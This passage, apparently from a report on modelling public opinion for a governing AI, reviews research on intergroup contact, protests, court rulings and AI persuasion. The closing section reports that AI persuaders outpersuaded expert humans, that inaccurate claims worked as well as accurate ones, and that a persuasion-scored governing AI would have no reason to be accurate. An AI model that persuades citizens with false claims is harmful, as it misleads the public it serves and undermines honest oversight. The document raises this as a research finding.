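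Random assignment deals with selection more directly, because chance decides who has contact. *What we have learned since Pettigrew and Tropp* (Paluck, Green and Green, 2019) reports that only 5% of the 515 studies used it. The paper collected 27 experiments that assigned contact at random and measured the outcome at least a day after contact began. Their average effect was 0.39 standard deviations, so selection did not seem to have inflated the earlier figure much.

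But the larger experiments tended to find smaller effects. For three experiments, researchers had published a detailed analysis plan in advance, and the effects in these averaged 0.016, compared with 0.451 in the rest. Three experiments are too few to be conclusive, but the pattern suggested that researchers were reporting their results selectively.

### How selective reporting inflates an average

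Publication bias means that studies with statistically significant results are more likely to be published. Suppose contact has a true effect of 0.1 standard deviations everywhere, and journals publish only significant positive results. The table shows what readers would see from experiments of three sizes.

| People in each group | Smallest significant effect | Share of experiments published | Average published effect |
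|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.39 | 7% | 0.48 |
| 200 | 0.20 | 17% | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 0.09 | 61% | 0.13 |

A small experiment can reach significance only if chance greatly exaggerates the effect. A review of the smallest published experiments would therefore report nearly five times the true effect, even if every researcher analyzed the data honestly. Adding more small experiments to the review would make this overestimate look more certain.

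Choosing which outcome to emphasize has a similar result. If a researcher with 50 people in each group measures five unrelated outcomes and emphasizes the largest effect, that effect will average about 0.33.

Researchers can prevent much of this by preregistering an experiment, which means publicly recording the design and main outcomes before seeing the results. Lowe (2025), in *Has Intergroup Contact Delivered?*, searched three public registries and found 53 suitable experiments. Results were available for 41, with 39,623 participants in 23 countries. Lowe counted only the outcomes preregistered as primary, and in this set the less precise experiments no longer found larger effects.

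The average effect of contact alone was 0.08 standard deviations, equivalent to raising a yes-or-no outcome from 50% to 54%. Programs that combined contact with something else, such as job training, averaged 0.13. Lowe could find no results for 12 of the 53 experiments, so the averages may still be biased by which results were available.

Clochard's *Reducing Prejudice* (2026) covers a broader set of 61 papers, including experiments that were not preregistered, and reports an average effect of 0.29. Two corrections for selective reporting reduced this to 0.24 and 0.17, and the preregistered experiments averaged 0.15.

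| Review | Evidence | Average effect in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Pettigrew and Tropp | 515 studies, mostly observational | 0.43 |
| Paluck, Green and Green | 27 experiments | 0.39 |
| Lowe | 41 preregistered experiments | 0.08 for contact alone, 0.13 for combined programs |
| Clochard | 61 papers with experiments | 0.29 overall, 0.15 if preregistered |

The results of the two recent reviews differ less than their headline figures do. Clochard's 0.15 covers contact alone and combined programs together, while Lowe estimates 0.08 for contact alone and 0.13 for combined programs. A model could reasonably start from an average effect of about 0.1.

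### Why effects differ between programs

The average effect does not reliably predict the effect of any single program. Lowe estimates that true effects vary between settings with a standard deviation of about 0.1. The effect of a new program of contact alone has a 50% chance of falling between 0 and 0.15 and a 95% chance of falling between −0.2 and 0.35. About one program in four would increase prejudice or leave it unchanged.

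Allport's conditions do little to predict which programs those will be. Clochard asked online participants to rate how well each experiment met the conditions, and compared the ratings with the results. Even the best combination of the conditions and other features, such as year of publication and type of contact, explained less than 30% of the variation in results. Experiments with more strongly shared goals found smaller effects. But nearly all the experiments involved shared goals to some degree, so the comparison can't show what happens without them. In Lowe's review, the 14 face-to-face experiments that met all four conditions had slightly smaller effects than the rest.

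Experiments that vary one condition at random provide better evidence, and they tend to find that the condition helps. Lowe describes an experiment in Mexico in which supporters of opposing parties worked in pairs on a ten-minute task. In some pairs both partners had an equal say, and in others only one partner's answers counted. Both kinds of contact made people more tolerant at first, but the effect lasted only among those who had met as equals.

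The strongest predictor of effect size in Lowe's data was whether people met online. Effects were about 0.25 standard deviations larger in the seven online experiments, six of which paired supporters of opposing political parties. People may be less anxious when they chat by text, but they may also be more likely to give the answers they think the researchers want. A model shouldn't include an advantage for online contact until an experiment has tested for one by randomly assigning people to meet online or in person.

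### Football teams in Iraq

In 2014, the armed group Islamic State captured the Iraqi city of Mosul and drove about 100,000 Christians from their homes. Many of them believed that Muslim neighbors had been complicit. *Building social cohesion between Christians and Muslims through soccer in post-ISIS Iraq* (Mousa, 2020) tested whether playing football together could repair relations. Forty-two amateur Christian teams in two northern cities joined two-month leagues, and each added three players. The new players were Muslims, who had also fled Islamic State, on a random half of the teams and Christians on the other half.

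Some Christian players objected at first. By about midseason, according to Müller and colleagues, some had pooled money to pay their Muslim teammates' taxi fares. The table compares Christians on mixed teams with Christians on all-Christian teams.

| Behavior | Effect of having Muslim teammates |
|---|---|
| Trained with Muslims at least weekly, six months later | +49 points |
| Voted for a Muslim on another team to win a sportsmanship prize | +26 points |
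| Agreed to join a mixed team next season | +13 points |
| Attended a mixed neighborhood dinner | None detectable |
| Used a restaurant voucher in mostly Muslim Mosul | None detectable |
| Gave $1 to a neutral charity instead of a Christian one | None detectable |

The training result is partly due to teams staying together, though 15% of the mixed teams also recruited Muslims from elsewhere. The vote is better evidence that the effect spread beyond teammates, because players could not vote for anyone on their own team. But the effect did not extend beyond other players in the league.

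Mousa notes that visiting Mosul, 40 minutes by car, takes more effort than casting a vote. But effort and expense can't fully explain the pattern, since the dinner was local and the donation was only a dollar. Playing with Muslims also didn't make Christians more comfortable with Muslim neighbors or less likely to blame Muslim civilians for Christian suffering. It did raise a measure of belief in national unity by 0.43 standard deviations, mainly because more players came to see ethnic and religious divisions as arbitrary.

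The answers about neighbors indicate that Christians in the area were not ready for mixed housing, but an administrator who saw only the training figures might conclude that they were. Lowe compared preregistered experiments that measured both views of the whole group and outcomes that included the people met. The effects on views of the whole group were 0.14 to 0.20 standard deviations smaller. The comparison uses only about a dozen experiments, but it agrees with the Iraqi result.

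### Teammates and opponents in India

Football players also meet their opponents, and this contact may have a different effect. *Types of Contact* (Lowe, 2021) tested this with cricket leagues for Indian men from different castes, which are hereditary social groups. The study chose at random who joined a league, whether a player's teammates came from his own caste or from several, and which teams he faced.

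Playing alongside men from other castes led players to make more friends across castes, trade more efficiently and favor their own caste less. Men whose teammates all came from other castes later picked about 50% more other-caste players for a future team. They also traded and made friends with other-caste men outside their team, though these effects were weaker and limited to the village's social network.

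Playing against other castes generally reduced interaction between castes, but the estimates for opponents are imprecise. Rivalry did no visible harm in Iraq, where matches between mixed and all-Christian teams produced no more yellow or red cards than other matches. A model that counted only how often groups meet would treat teammates and opponents the same, so it also needs to record the kind of meeting.

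The cricket experiment also varied whether players earned money for their own performance or their team's. Contact with teammates worked about equally well in both cases, which suggests that teammates can still share a common goal when there is some competition between them.

The effect of contact also depends on what people would otherwise have been doing. In a Nigerian experiment that Lowe reviews, Christian and Muslim men took a 16-week computer course in mixed or single-religion classes. Men in the mixed classes discriminated less than men in the single-religion classes, but only because the single-religion classes had made men discriminate more than those who took no course. A forecast of mixing's effect therefore has to specify the alternative.

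### Can small effects add up?

Half of the programs in Lowe's review involved an hour of contact or less, and half introduced each participant to only one member of the other group. Pettigrew and Tropp's studies included people who had lived or worked together for years. A short program could therefore have a small effect even if a lifetime of mixed schools, workplaces and friendships has a large one.

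How much the effects of contact accumulate depends on how fast they fade. Suppose each year of ordinary contact improves someone's view of another group by 0.05 standard deviations. If nothing fades, ten years will add 0.5. If a fifth of the accumulated effect disappears each year, the total will never exceed 0.25, and if half disappears, it will level off at 0.1.

The evidence is mixed on whether the effects of contact fade. Norwegian men who shared rooms with women during an eight-week military boot camp had more egalitarian attitudes afterwards, but the difference had vanished six months later. Friendships that Hindu and Muslim boys formed at a two-week camp in India fully persisted a year later. Clochard found no sign of fading overall, but suggests that researchers may follow up mainly when the first results look good.

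Several experiments with long contact also had disappointing results. Lowe describes a Hungarian study that randomly assigned school desks to more than 2,000 students, giving some of them several hundred hours beside a classmate from another ethnic group. The study detected no effect on discrimination or friendship. A training program in Afghanistan gave locals and migrants over 300 hours of contact but didn't change the locals' attitudes or behavior. Neither Lowe nor Clochard found that longer contact generally had larger effects.

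Defenders can reply that sharing a desk is not the same as being friends. Researchers can assign people to be roommates or teammates, but they can't assign them to become friends, so most evidence about friendship is still subject to selection bias. The long-term effect of close friendship may well be larger than 0.1, but no experiment has isolated it.

Lowe points out that changing a seating plan to increase contact costs almost nothing, so even an effect of 0.05 could justify it. Experiments may also underestimate the effect of contact if participants influence friends in the comparison group. In Nigeria, ten communities of farmers and herders spent 18 months running joint projects and discussing their disputes, while five others served as a comparison. Attitudes improved in the ten communities even though most residents had not taken part directly, perhaps because the perceived norm had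 changed. The size of this effect is very uncertain because the study included only 15 communities.

### A forecast with the wrong effect

Suppose 47% of a city's adults support a rule that stops landlords from refusing immigrants. The city plans a program that will bring 30% of adults into contact with immigrants, and a governing AI has to forecast support after the program. The table assumes that underlying views follow a bell curve, that participants start with the same spread of views as everyone else, and that nobody else's views change.

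| Assumed effect | Support among participants | Support in the whole city |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 standard deviations | 63% | 51.7% |
| 0.1 standard deviations | 51% | 48.2% |

With an effect of 0.4, the model would forecast a majority that the program is unlikely to produce. When later surveys showed about 48%, an analyst who trusted the 0.4 might blame the 3.5-point shortfall on a backlash or poor management and try to fix a problem that didn't exist.

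Even the lower forecast needs a wide range, because effects of −0.2 and 0.35, the ends of Lowe's 95% interval, would put citywide support at 44.6% and 51.1%. If the true effect was 0.1 and half of it faded within a year, support would fall back to 47.6%, a change too small for a survey of 1,000 people to detect.

A simple version of what the model needs is

average change after t years = p × g × sᵗ

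where p is the share of people who gain contact, g is the effect on their view of the other group as a whole, and s is the share of the effect that survives each year. The model should draw g from a wide distribution centered near 0.1, and use a separate, larger effect for behavior toward the people actually met. Support for a policy may need its own, smaller value. Norwegian soldiers who shared rooms with ethnic minorities came to think better of immigrants' work ethic, but no more of them said that immigrants made Norway a better place to live.

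Estimating p requires data on who meets whom in schools, workplaces and neighborhoods, and in what role. Group size also limits p. If immigrants are 10% of a city, each would have to meet nine other residents for every other resident to meet one immigrant. The model should also estimate g separately for each group. At the Indian camp, being on a team with more boys of the other religion had a negative effect on Hindus, the majority, and an apparently positive effect on Muslims.

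The model must also account for selection, because people outside an experiment choose their contacts. A voluntary program will mostly attract people who are already tolerant, so p may be close to zero among those whose views the city most hopes to change. The model should estimate p separately for people with different starting views, and should never use the gap in attitudes between people with and without immigrant friends as its estimate of g.

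A model of national opinion can usually treat the effect of a single short program as noise, because the program reaches few people and changes their views only slightly. A housing or school policy that changes who meets whom for decades needs its own term, because its effects would all push opinion in the same direction and could accumulate.

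## Estimating the effect of protest and moral shocks

Contact changes a few people at a time, but a protest or a shocking image can reach a whole country within days. Sometimes opinion jumps in response and then drifts back, but more often it hardly moves. Before later surveys are available, a model has to estimate how much of any jump will last.

### How shocks draw people into movements

In *Recruiting Strangers and Friends* (1995), the sociologists James Jasper and Jane Poulsen studied how moral shocks (events or images that provoke outrage) draw people into movements. Most researchers at the time thought people joined movements through friends, relatives and fellow activists. Jasper and Poulsen surveyed protesters and found that fewer animal-rights protesters than anti-nuclear protesters gave family, friends or earlier activism as reasons for joining. They concluded that a movement without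 such networks may need moral shocks to recruit strangers. The most effective shocks come from a symbol that stands for the whole cause, such as a photograph of an animal in a laboratory.

The survey reached only people who had already joined. If a photograph recruits one viewer in a thousand and leaves the rest unmoved, the recruits surveyed will still say that it mattered a great deal. The evidence helps explain how activists came to a cause, but it can't show whether the public changed its mind. A governing AI that learned about moral shocks from activists' accounts would greatly overestimate how much such shocks affect everyone else.

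### Revealing views, emboldening people and changing minds

A protest can reveal views that people already hold, embolden others to voice theirs, or change what people think, and each effect produces different evidence.

| Effect of the protest | Anonymous survey answers | Public speech |
|---|---|---|
| Reveals existing views | No change | The protesters' views become visible |
| Emboldens people | No change | More people speak up |
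| Changes minds | Change | Changes too, where people feel free to speak |

Susanne Lohmann's theory of protest emphasizes the first effect, in which leaders and other citizens learn from turnout how much discontent there is. A model should use this kind of protest as an observation to correct its estimate of the state, but the protest hasn't changed anyone's values. Emboldening people reduces preference falsification, but it doesn't necessarily change their private views.

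Turnout is also a poor measure of discontent because it depends on things unrelated to opinion, such as the weather. Researchers have used the weather to estimate the effects of protests.

### What rain can reveal

The Tea Party was a conservative American movement that opposed the federal government's response to the 2008 financial crisis. On April 15, 2009, the deadline for filing tax returns, between 440,000 and 810,000 people attended its rallies in 542 counties. Comparing places with large and small rallies would be a poor way to estimate the effect of protest, because places with large rallies may already have been moving to the right.

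*Do Political Protests Matter?* (Madestam, Shoag and colleagues, 2013) therefore compared counties that were equally likely to have rain on an April day, but where it rained in only some on the day of the rallies. Rain lowered the share of the population attending by 0.082 percentage points, about half the average of 0.16%. A model that treated turnout as a direct measure of support would have estimated only about half as much support in the wet counties as in the dry ones.

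If rain affects later outcomes only through turnout, then

effect of turnout = (difference in outcome between dry and wet counties) ÷ (difference in turnout between them)

Madestam and colleagues estimated that each additional 0.1% of the population at the rallies raised the Republican share of the vote in the 2010 congressional elections by 1.9 points. Given the difference in rally attendance, this implies that the Republican share was about 1.6 points higher in dry counties than in rainy ones. Good weather also increased the number of local organizers by about 13% and roughly doubled attendance at the following year's rallies.

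This is a problem for the view that protests only reveal opinion. Politicians can't learn what local people believe from one day's rain. If they misjudged opinion because of the rain, later evidence should have corrected the mistake, but the effect on how members of Congress voted did not shrink over time. Madestam and colleagues think the rallies brought together strangers who then formed local groups and influenced their neighbors.

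Some of the extra votes probably came from people who already agreed with the movement, because larger rallies also increased turnout, mainly to the benefit of Republicans. Survey answers moved toward Tea Party positions as well, which suggests that the rallies also persuaded some people. The 2017 Women's March, which began the day after Donald Trump's inauguration, had similar electoral effects. Where the weather was good for marching, turnout rose in the 2018 congressional elections and candidates from historically underrepresented groups won a larger share of the vote.

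### Objections to rainfall studies

The method works only if rain does not affect the outcome by some other route. Mellon points out in *Rain, rain, go away* that researchers have used weather to estimate the effects of many different things, which is itself evidence that rain acts by many routes. Mellon reviewed 289 studies and identified 194 potential violations of this condition.

The objection is weaker against the Tea Party study than against many others, since it is hard to see how one wet day in April could affect an election eighteen months later except through the rallies. But rain may have changed more than attendance. Local newspapers ran about 20% to 25% fewer articles on the movement where it rained, and a wet rally may also have been shorter or less inspiring. The study is therefore better evidence that a successful first rally matters than that each additional protester wins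 a particular number of votes.

Another problem is that neighboring counties tend to get rain together and also tend to vote alike. *Spurious Weather Effects* (2015) shows in simulations that standard tests can then indicate an effect where none exists in up to 99% of cases. One check is to repeat the analysis with rain from days without protests. Madestam and colleagues did this with dates from 1980 to 2008, and none produced a cumulative effect as large as the one for the day of the rallies. An analysis of the 2020 protests that allowed for links between neighboring counties found that the usual rainfall method overstated the effect on votes about threefold. A model should discount any rainfall estimate that lacks a check of this kind.

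### Nonviolent and violent protest in the 1960s

*Agenda Seeding* (Wasow, 2020) examined how Black-led protests between 1960 and 1972 affected presidential elections. The study counted a county as exposed if a protest of at least ten people took place within 100 miles in the two years before an election. It followed the same counties over several elections, which removes the influence of lasting differences between them. For the riots after Martin Luther King Jr.'s assassination in April 1968, Wasow also used rainfall to estimate their effect.

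| Protest and method | Change in the Democratic vote, in mostly white counties |
|---|---|
| Nonviolent, same counties over time | About +1.6 points |
| Violent, same counties over time | −2.2 to −5.4 points |
| Violent, April 1968, rainfall | −5.6 to −7.9 points |

About 95% of the April 1968 protests happened in the week after King's death. Rain in that week predicted the November vote, but rain earlier or later in April did not. This supports a causal effect, though two comparison periods are a weaker check than the many dates in the Tea Party study. Simpler comparisons of exposed and unexposed counties in 1968 give a loss of only 1.6 to 1.8 points, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

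Wasow also simulated the 1968 election 10,000 times without the riots. The Democrat, Hubert Humphrey, who actually lost to Richard Nixon, won about 75% of the simulations. Wasow assumed an average effect of 1.96 points with a standard deviation of only a quarter of a point, so the simulations understate the uncertainty.

Hardly any voters saw these protests in person, and Wasow argues that the effect came through news coverage. In a sample of newspaper articles, "march" was about two and a half times as common in coverage of nonviolent protests, and "shot" about three times as common in coverage of violent ones. Police violence against peaceful protesters increased coverage, and the articles still tended to describe a struggle for rights. When protesters used violence, coverage emphasized disorder, regardless of what the police did.

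The same tactic can move opinion in different directions. Wasow cites a study by Ryan Enos, Aaron Kaufman and Melissa Sands, which found that voters became more supportive of some education ballot measures after the 1992 Los Angeles riot. In Stanford Social Innovation Review, Enos cautions against applying the results from the 1960s to the present, because racial attitudes have changed and the riots of that decade were far more destructive. A model could start by assuming that violence by protesters reduces their support, but it should allow for the opposite result.

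### The George Floyd protests

Researchers can estimate the effect of a sudden event by comparing surveys taken just before and just after it. On May 25, 2020, a police officer in Minneapolis killed George Floyd, an unarmed Black man. A video of the killing appeared the next day, and protests had spread across the country by May 27. In *The Opinion-Mobilizing Effect of Social Protest against Police Violence*, Reny and Newman (2021) used a national survey that was already questioning about 900 people a day. They fitted one trend to the answers before May 28 and another to the answers from that day on, and measured the jump between them.

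Unfavorable views of the police rose by 0.27 standard deviations, and perceived discrimination against Black Americans rose by 0.16. The first increase is more than twice the effect a model might predict for a typical contact program. Attitudes to unrelated groups, such as Jews and evangelical Christians, barely changed, so a general shift in mood or a change in who answered the survey probably doesn't explain the increases.

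The average effect combines very different responses. Nearly all the change in views came from strong Democrats and people with little racial prejudice. The views of conservatives and people with more prejudice either stayed the same or shifted slightly and soon returned to their earlier level. The protests therefore widened an existing gap. A model that applied the average effect to everyone would forecast growing agreement about the police when disagreement was actually growing.

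White Americans' views moved back toward their earlier level over the following weeks, while the change among Black, Latino and Asian Americans lasted longer. Among strong Democrats and people with little prejudice, the effect had shrunk considerably several months later but had not disappeared. The survey data end in September 2020, so they can't show whether the effect lasted a year. The design also measures fading less reliably than the initial jump, because the more weeks pass, the more other events could change opinion.

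George Floyd's killing, the video, the protests and the news coverage came within a few days of one another, so it is hard to tell which of them changed people's views. Reny and Newman looked at 15 other police killings of unarmed Black civilians that did not set off nationwide protests and found little or no change in attitudes to the police, but those killings also received much less news coverage. After Floyd's killing, views changed by about the same amount in counties with and without protests, and only among people who followed politics or the news. National coverage therefore probably predicts such changes better than the number of marches in a particular city.

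Neither survey question measures values directly. How much discrimination exists is a question of fact, and a person who has always valued equal treatment may think worse of the police after learning how they treat others.

### How typical the Floyd protests were

Researchers tend to study famous protests, which are the ones most likely to have had an effect. Gethin and Pons (2024), in *Social Movements and Public Opinion in the United States*, instead looked for every major wave of US protest between 2017 and 2022 and found 14, on subjects including gun control, immigration, climate change and women's rights. They tracked internet activity and survey answers before and after each wave began.

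Tweets about the issue rose sharply on the first day and returned to their usual level after about ten days. The share of people who named the issue among the country's most important problems rose by about 0.15 standard deviations in the first month, but the increase was gone after three or four months. Policy views generally did not change, except after the Floyd protests, when liberal answers on racial issues rose by about 4 percentage points nationally.

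The 2017 Women's March and the 2018 March for Our Lives, a protest for gun control, drew more people than the Floyd protests, so size doesn't explain why the Floyd protests were the exception. Gethin and Pons suggest that intense media coverage may be the reason. They also can't rule out that Floyd's killing, rather than the protests, changed people's views.

The evidence on policy views doesn't cover all 14 movements. The frequent survey covered five, and a yearly survey covered ten. A comparison of counties with and without protests could rule out local effects larger than about one percentage point, but it would miss any effect that reached the whole country through the media. All 14 movements were on the political left, so the results may not apply to conservative protests.

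These findings are compatible with the Tea Party study. Madestam and colleagues examined the event that launched a movement and measured organizing and votes over the next year and a half. Gethin and Pons mostly measured opinion within months, often for movements that already had organizations. A protest might help a movement find organizers and win elections without changing most people's views. For the general public's policy views, a model's prior should put most of the probability on a new protest having almost no effect and a small probability on a large effect.

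### Extreme tactics and moderate allies

Wasow's results raise the question of whether disruptive or violent tactics drive supporters away. Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff tested this in *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), with six experiments in which people learned about protests that used either mild tactics or extreme ones, such as blocking a highway or damaging property. Extreme tactics reduced support for the movement in all six experiments, across causes that included animal rights and opposition to abortion. In five of the six, support for the cause itself also fell. People also identified less with protesters who used extreme tactics, largely regardless of their own politics.

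An earlier experiment by Brent Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, *Does Violent Protest Backfire?* (2018), described clashes between white nationalists and anti-racist protesters. When the anti-racists used violence, people thought them less reasonable, supported them less, and supported the white nationalists more. Violence by the white nationalists did them little further damage, apparently because people already considered them unreasonable. The same act can therefore damage a respected group's standing more than a despised group's.

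Yet a radical group can help its moderate allies, which researchers call a positive radical flank effect. In 2022, Simpson, Willer and Feinberg published two experiments on the animal-rights and climate movements, with 2,772 participants. People supported a moderate group more when they also read about a radical group in the same movement, because the moderates looked more reasonable by comparison. Radical tactics produced this effect, but a radical agenda did not.

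Markus Ostarek and colleagues found a similar pattern outside the laboratory in 2024. They surveyed 1,415 people in Britain before and after the climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted a motorway for a week. Those who became more aware of Just Stop Oil came to identify more with Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group. But awareness was not randomly assigned, so people whose interest in the climate was growing anyway might have noticed both groups more.

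A model therefore needs separate estimates of support for the radicals, the moderates and the policy both want. If an agency asked only about "the climate movement", a loss of support for one group could hide a gain for the other. The experiments measured reactions to short descriptions, usually within minutes, so they are better evidence of the direction of these effects than of how long they last.

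### Tired activists and quiet periods

Protest waves usually end because people get tired. Wang, Cianfanelli and colleagues (2026), in *A Minimal Dynamical Model for Incubation—Outbreak Transitions in Social Norm Diffusion*, show how a movement might fall quiet for this reason and later return without any new shock. Their model tracks the share of people who privately support a new norm, x, and the share who publicly advocate it, y:

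rate of change of x = α(1 − x)y

rate of change of y = β(x − y)y − γy

Advocates persuade unconvinced people at a rate set by α and bring silent supporters into public debate at a rate set by β. They tire and fall silent at rate γ. Advocacy grows only while silent supporters, x − y, make up more than γ/β of the public. Below that level, advocates fall silent faster than they recruit, but those who remain keep persuading people, so private support grows while public debate declines.

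The table applies these equations to two invented movements. In both, 30% of the public privately supports the norm at the start, α and β are equal, and γ is half as large.

| Advocates at the start | Lowest level of advocacy | Advocates in the end | Private support in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0% | 0% | 43% |
| 4% | 0.3% | 50% | 100% |

If advocates tire after a month on average, advocacy in the second movement stays below 1% for almost three years before it takes off. An analyst who watched only marches and speeches would probably conclude that both movements had died out. A survey of 1,000 people could not reliably tell them apart at the start either, because its margin of error is about 1.2 points.

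Wang and colleagues did not fit their model to data, so nobody knows how often real movements behave this way. Private support also can never fall in their equations, so the model cannot represent backlash or loss of interest. Most quiet movements may be over. Pollsters should keep asking about private views after a protest leaves the news, because the answers could distinguish a movement that is still gaining support from one that has stopped.

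### Brief shocks with lasting effects

A model can reasonably treat a typical march as noise, because public attention fades within weeks and most protests leave policy views unchanged. But it would be a mistake to do the same for the few shocks whose effects outlast that attention.

A shock can lead to laws that outlast the public's attention. The share of Americans who called civil rights the country's most important problem, a measure of attention, rose from about 5% in December 1962 to 48% in mid-1963, and then fell almost as fast. But Congress passed the Civil Rights Act in 1964 and the Voting Rights Act in 1965, and both remained in force after the public turned to other matters. Wasow found that nonviolent protest on one day helped to predict what members of Congress talked about the next. This is weaker evidence of cause than the comparisons of votes, but the order of events is consistent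 with protest influencing Congress.

Organizations can also prolong the effect, as the Tea Party's local groups did after a single afternoon of rallies. In other cases, the effect appears only as young people grow up. Gethin and Pons cite research by Daniel Hungerman and Vivek Moorthy, who found that the first Earth Day, a nationwide environmental protest in 1970, increased long-run support for the environment, but only among people who were of school age at the time. A survey of adults in 1971 might have shown no effect, but national opinion would have shifted later as those children grew up and replaced older generations.

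Soumyajit Mazumder's *The Persistent Effect of U.S. Civil Rights Protests on Political Attitudes* (2018) reports the longest-lasting effect in this research. Decades after the protests, white people in counties that had experienced them were more likely to be Democrats and to support affirmative action, and they expressed less racial resentment, than white people in other counties. But activists did not choose those counties at random. Some of them may already have been more liberal or changing faster, and people with liberal views may have moved there since. The finding is therefore weaker evidence of a lasting effect than a study in which chance decided where protests succeeded.

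Protest can also do lasting harm to the protesters' cause. Gethin and Pons cite studies of Hamburg in 1932 and of Hong Kong's Umbrella Movement as examples of protest that led to polarization or a backlash at the polls. If such a backlash brings a new government to power, its laws may remain in force after the backlash fades.

### A response with two parts and two signs

The model should divide each group's response to a shock into a part that fades and a part that stays:

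shift after t months = F × ½^(t/h) + L

F is the part of the effect that fades, h is the number of months F takes to halve, and L is the part that stays. Each group needs its own F and L, and either can be negative. In this invented example, two groups each make up half of the public, and h is three months. For group A, F is 0.24 and L is 0.06. For group B, F is −0.08 and L is −0.06. F and L are in standard deviations.

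| Time since the shock | Group A | Group B | National average | Gap opened between the groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At once | +0.30 | −0.14 | +0.08 | 0.44 |
| 3 months | +0.18 | −0.10 | +0.04 | 0.28 |
| 6 months | +0.12 | −0.08 | +0.02 | 0.20 |
| Eventually | +0.06 | −0.06 | 0 | 0.12 |

An agency that tracked only the average would conclude that the shock had no lasting effect, even though the two groups had moved permanently apart. The groups should be defined using measures taken before the shock, such as earlier party support. Otherwise, people switching parties because of the event would look like a change in opinion within each party.

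Estimating F and h requires surveys every week or so that are already running when the shock comes. A yearly survey might capture only L, mixed with the effects of everything else that happened that year. Nobody can forecast the date of the next shocking video, so the model can treat the timing of shocks as random. It should still widen its forecast ranges to allow for them, and begin estimating the response as soon as one occurs.

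The model should represent the effects of laws, parties and organizations separately, because these effects can grow while the original reaction fades. After each large shock, it should record whether the shock produced a law, a change in a party's position or a new organization that survives, and add a lasting influence on opinion only if it did. Suppose one shock in ten leads to a law that moves opinion by half a point a year. After twenty years, the average effect of a shock through such laws is one point, but one shock in ten has moved opinion by ten points and the rest have had no effect this way. The forecast should give both outcomes and their probabilities, which the model should revise once it is clear whether the law has passed.

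## Accounting for the influence of government and AI on values

A law can keep changing public opinion long after the protest that led to it, and the government that passes the law may also be the one using the model of public values. Election forecasters can usually ignore the effect of their forecasts on voters, but a governing AI can't ignore its own influence, because its laws, messages and even survey questions affect the people it is trying to measure. If its model leaves this influence out, the AI will count the results of its own past decisions as independent evidence that the public agrees with them.

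### A court ruling and the perceived norm

In June 2015, the US Supreme Court ruled in Obergefell v. Hodges that same-sex couples have a constitutional right to marry. Tankard and Paluck (2017), in *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage*, studied the ruling's influence in two ways. In one, an experiment run before the ruling, they recruited more than 1,600 people, according to ABA Journal's *Supreme Court decision on gay marriage shapes perception of social norms*. Some read an invented expert opinion that a favorable ruling was very likely, and others read that it was very unlikely. Those who read that it was likely thought other Americans were more supportive of same-sex marriage, and were more supportive themselves.

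Tankard and Paluck then surveyed 1,063 different people in five waves before and after the real decision. This time, people came to think that others had become more supportive, but their own opinions did not reliably change. Behavioral Scientist's *The Supreme Court Overturned Roe. Will Americans’ Views Toward Abortion Change?* reports that the surveys covered five months and that the pattern was the same among liberals and conservatives. In Association for Psychological Science's *Supreme Court Ruling on Gay Marriage Changed Perception of Norms*, Tankard explains that personal opinions are harder to change because they are tied to other views, such as religious ones.

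The study of the real ruling is closer to what a government would see, because many Americans probably expected the decision before it came, whereas the experiment compared two opposite predictions. But the ruling reached the whole country at once, so the study had no comparison group to show what would have happened without the ruling.

A governing AI's model should therefore allow for a law to change the perceived norm immediately, but private views more slowly or not at all. Public speech may follow the perceived norm, as it did in the donation experiment around the 2016 election, so it is a poor measure of a law's effect on values.

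### State laws and the pace of change

Many states legalized same-sex marriage at different times before the Supreme Court legalized it nationwide. Eugene Ofosu and colleagues used these differences in timing to study bias against gay people. They tracked explicit bias, which people report themselves, and implicit bias, which researchers infer from how quickly people link words and images. McGill University (2019) reports that bias was already falling and fell about twice as fast after a state legalized same-sex marriage. In 15 states that had not legalized it themselves, bias rose after the federal ruling. Hehman, one of the researchers, suggests that support in those states had not yet reached a tipping point.

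The faster decline can be consistent with the steady opinions that Tankard and Paluck found, because a change of pace takes time to show. Suppose bias on a 100-point scale falls by 1 point a year before a law and by 2 points a year after it. After five months, the law has made a difference of only 0.4 points, which is too small to detect with a panel of about 1,000 people. After ten years, the difference is 10 points.

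The law may not have caused all of the faster decline. A legislature is more likely to act when opinion in its state is already changing quickly, and Hehman accepts that law and opinion could each affect the other. Courts ordered legalization in some states, and the timing of those orders probably depended less on local opinion. Comparing those states with the ones whose legislatures chose to act would be a better test of the law's effect.

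*Local Legislation is Associated With Regional Transgender Attitudes* describes a similar acceleration in Europe. But *Homonegative attitudes after Obergefell v. Hodges* (Turnbull-Dugarte, 2020) found that attitudes to homosexuality in Israel became more negative after news of the American ruling, which had no legal force there. If a model used a neighboring country as its comparison group, it could miss such an effect or wrongly attribute an opposite effect to the country where the law changed.

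*Perceived psychosocial impacts of legalized same-sex marriage*, a research review, describes four possible responses to marriage laws identified by the political scientists Andrew Flores and Scott Barclay. Support for a practice can rise because the law makes it look legitimate, fall in a backlash, split as groups move apart, or stay the same because the law only reflects existing attitudes. The evidence is mixed but generally supports the first. A model should treat all four as possible for a new law and adjust their probabilities based on earlier local support.

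### How far a conversation with AI moves opinion

A law sends the same signal to everyone, but an AI system can also argue with each citizen separately. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how persuasive such conversations are in four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In three of them, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a persuader, and rated their agreement again. People were randomly assigned a human or an AI persuader, and a comparison group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. A typical conversation in the first experiment lasted 14 minutes.

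| Persuader | Average shift in agreement |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top tenth of entrants in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI, average of the first two experiments | 13.9 points |

The debaters had chosen the issues, prepared for hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The coaching let them practice against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking with AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with humans, depending on the group.

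The AI's advantage came largely from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. It did no better than the coached debaters when held to human speed and length. Persuaders who made more factual claims were more persuasive, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. People mostly couldn't tell when claims were false. Scoring a governing AI on how persuasive its messages are would therefore give it no reason to make them accurate.

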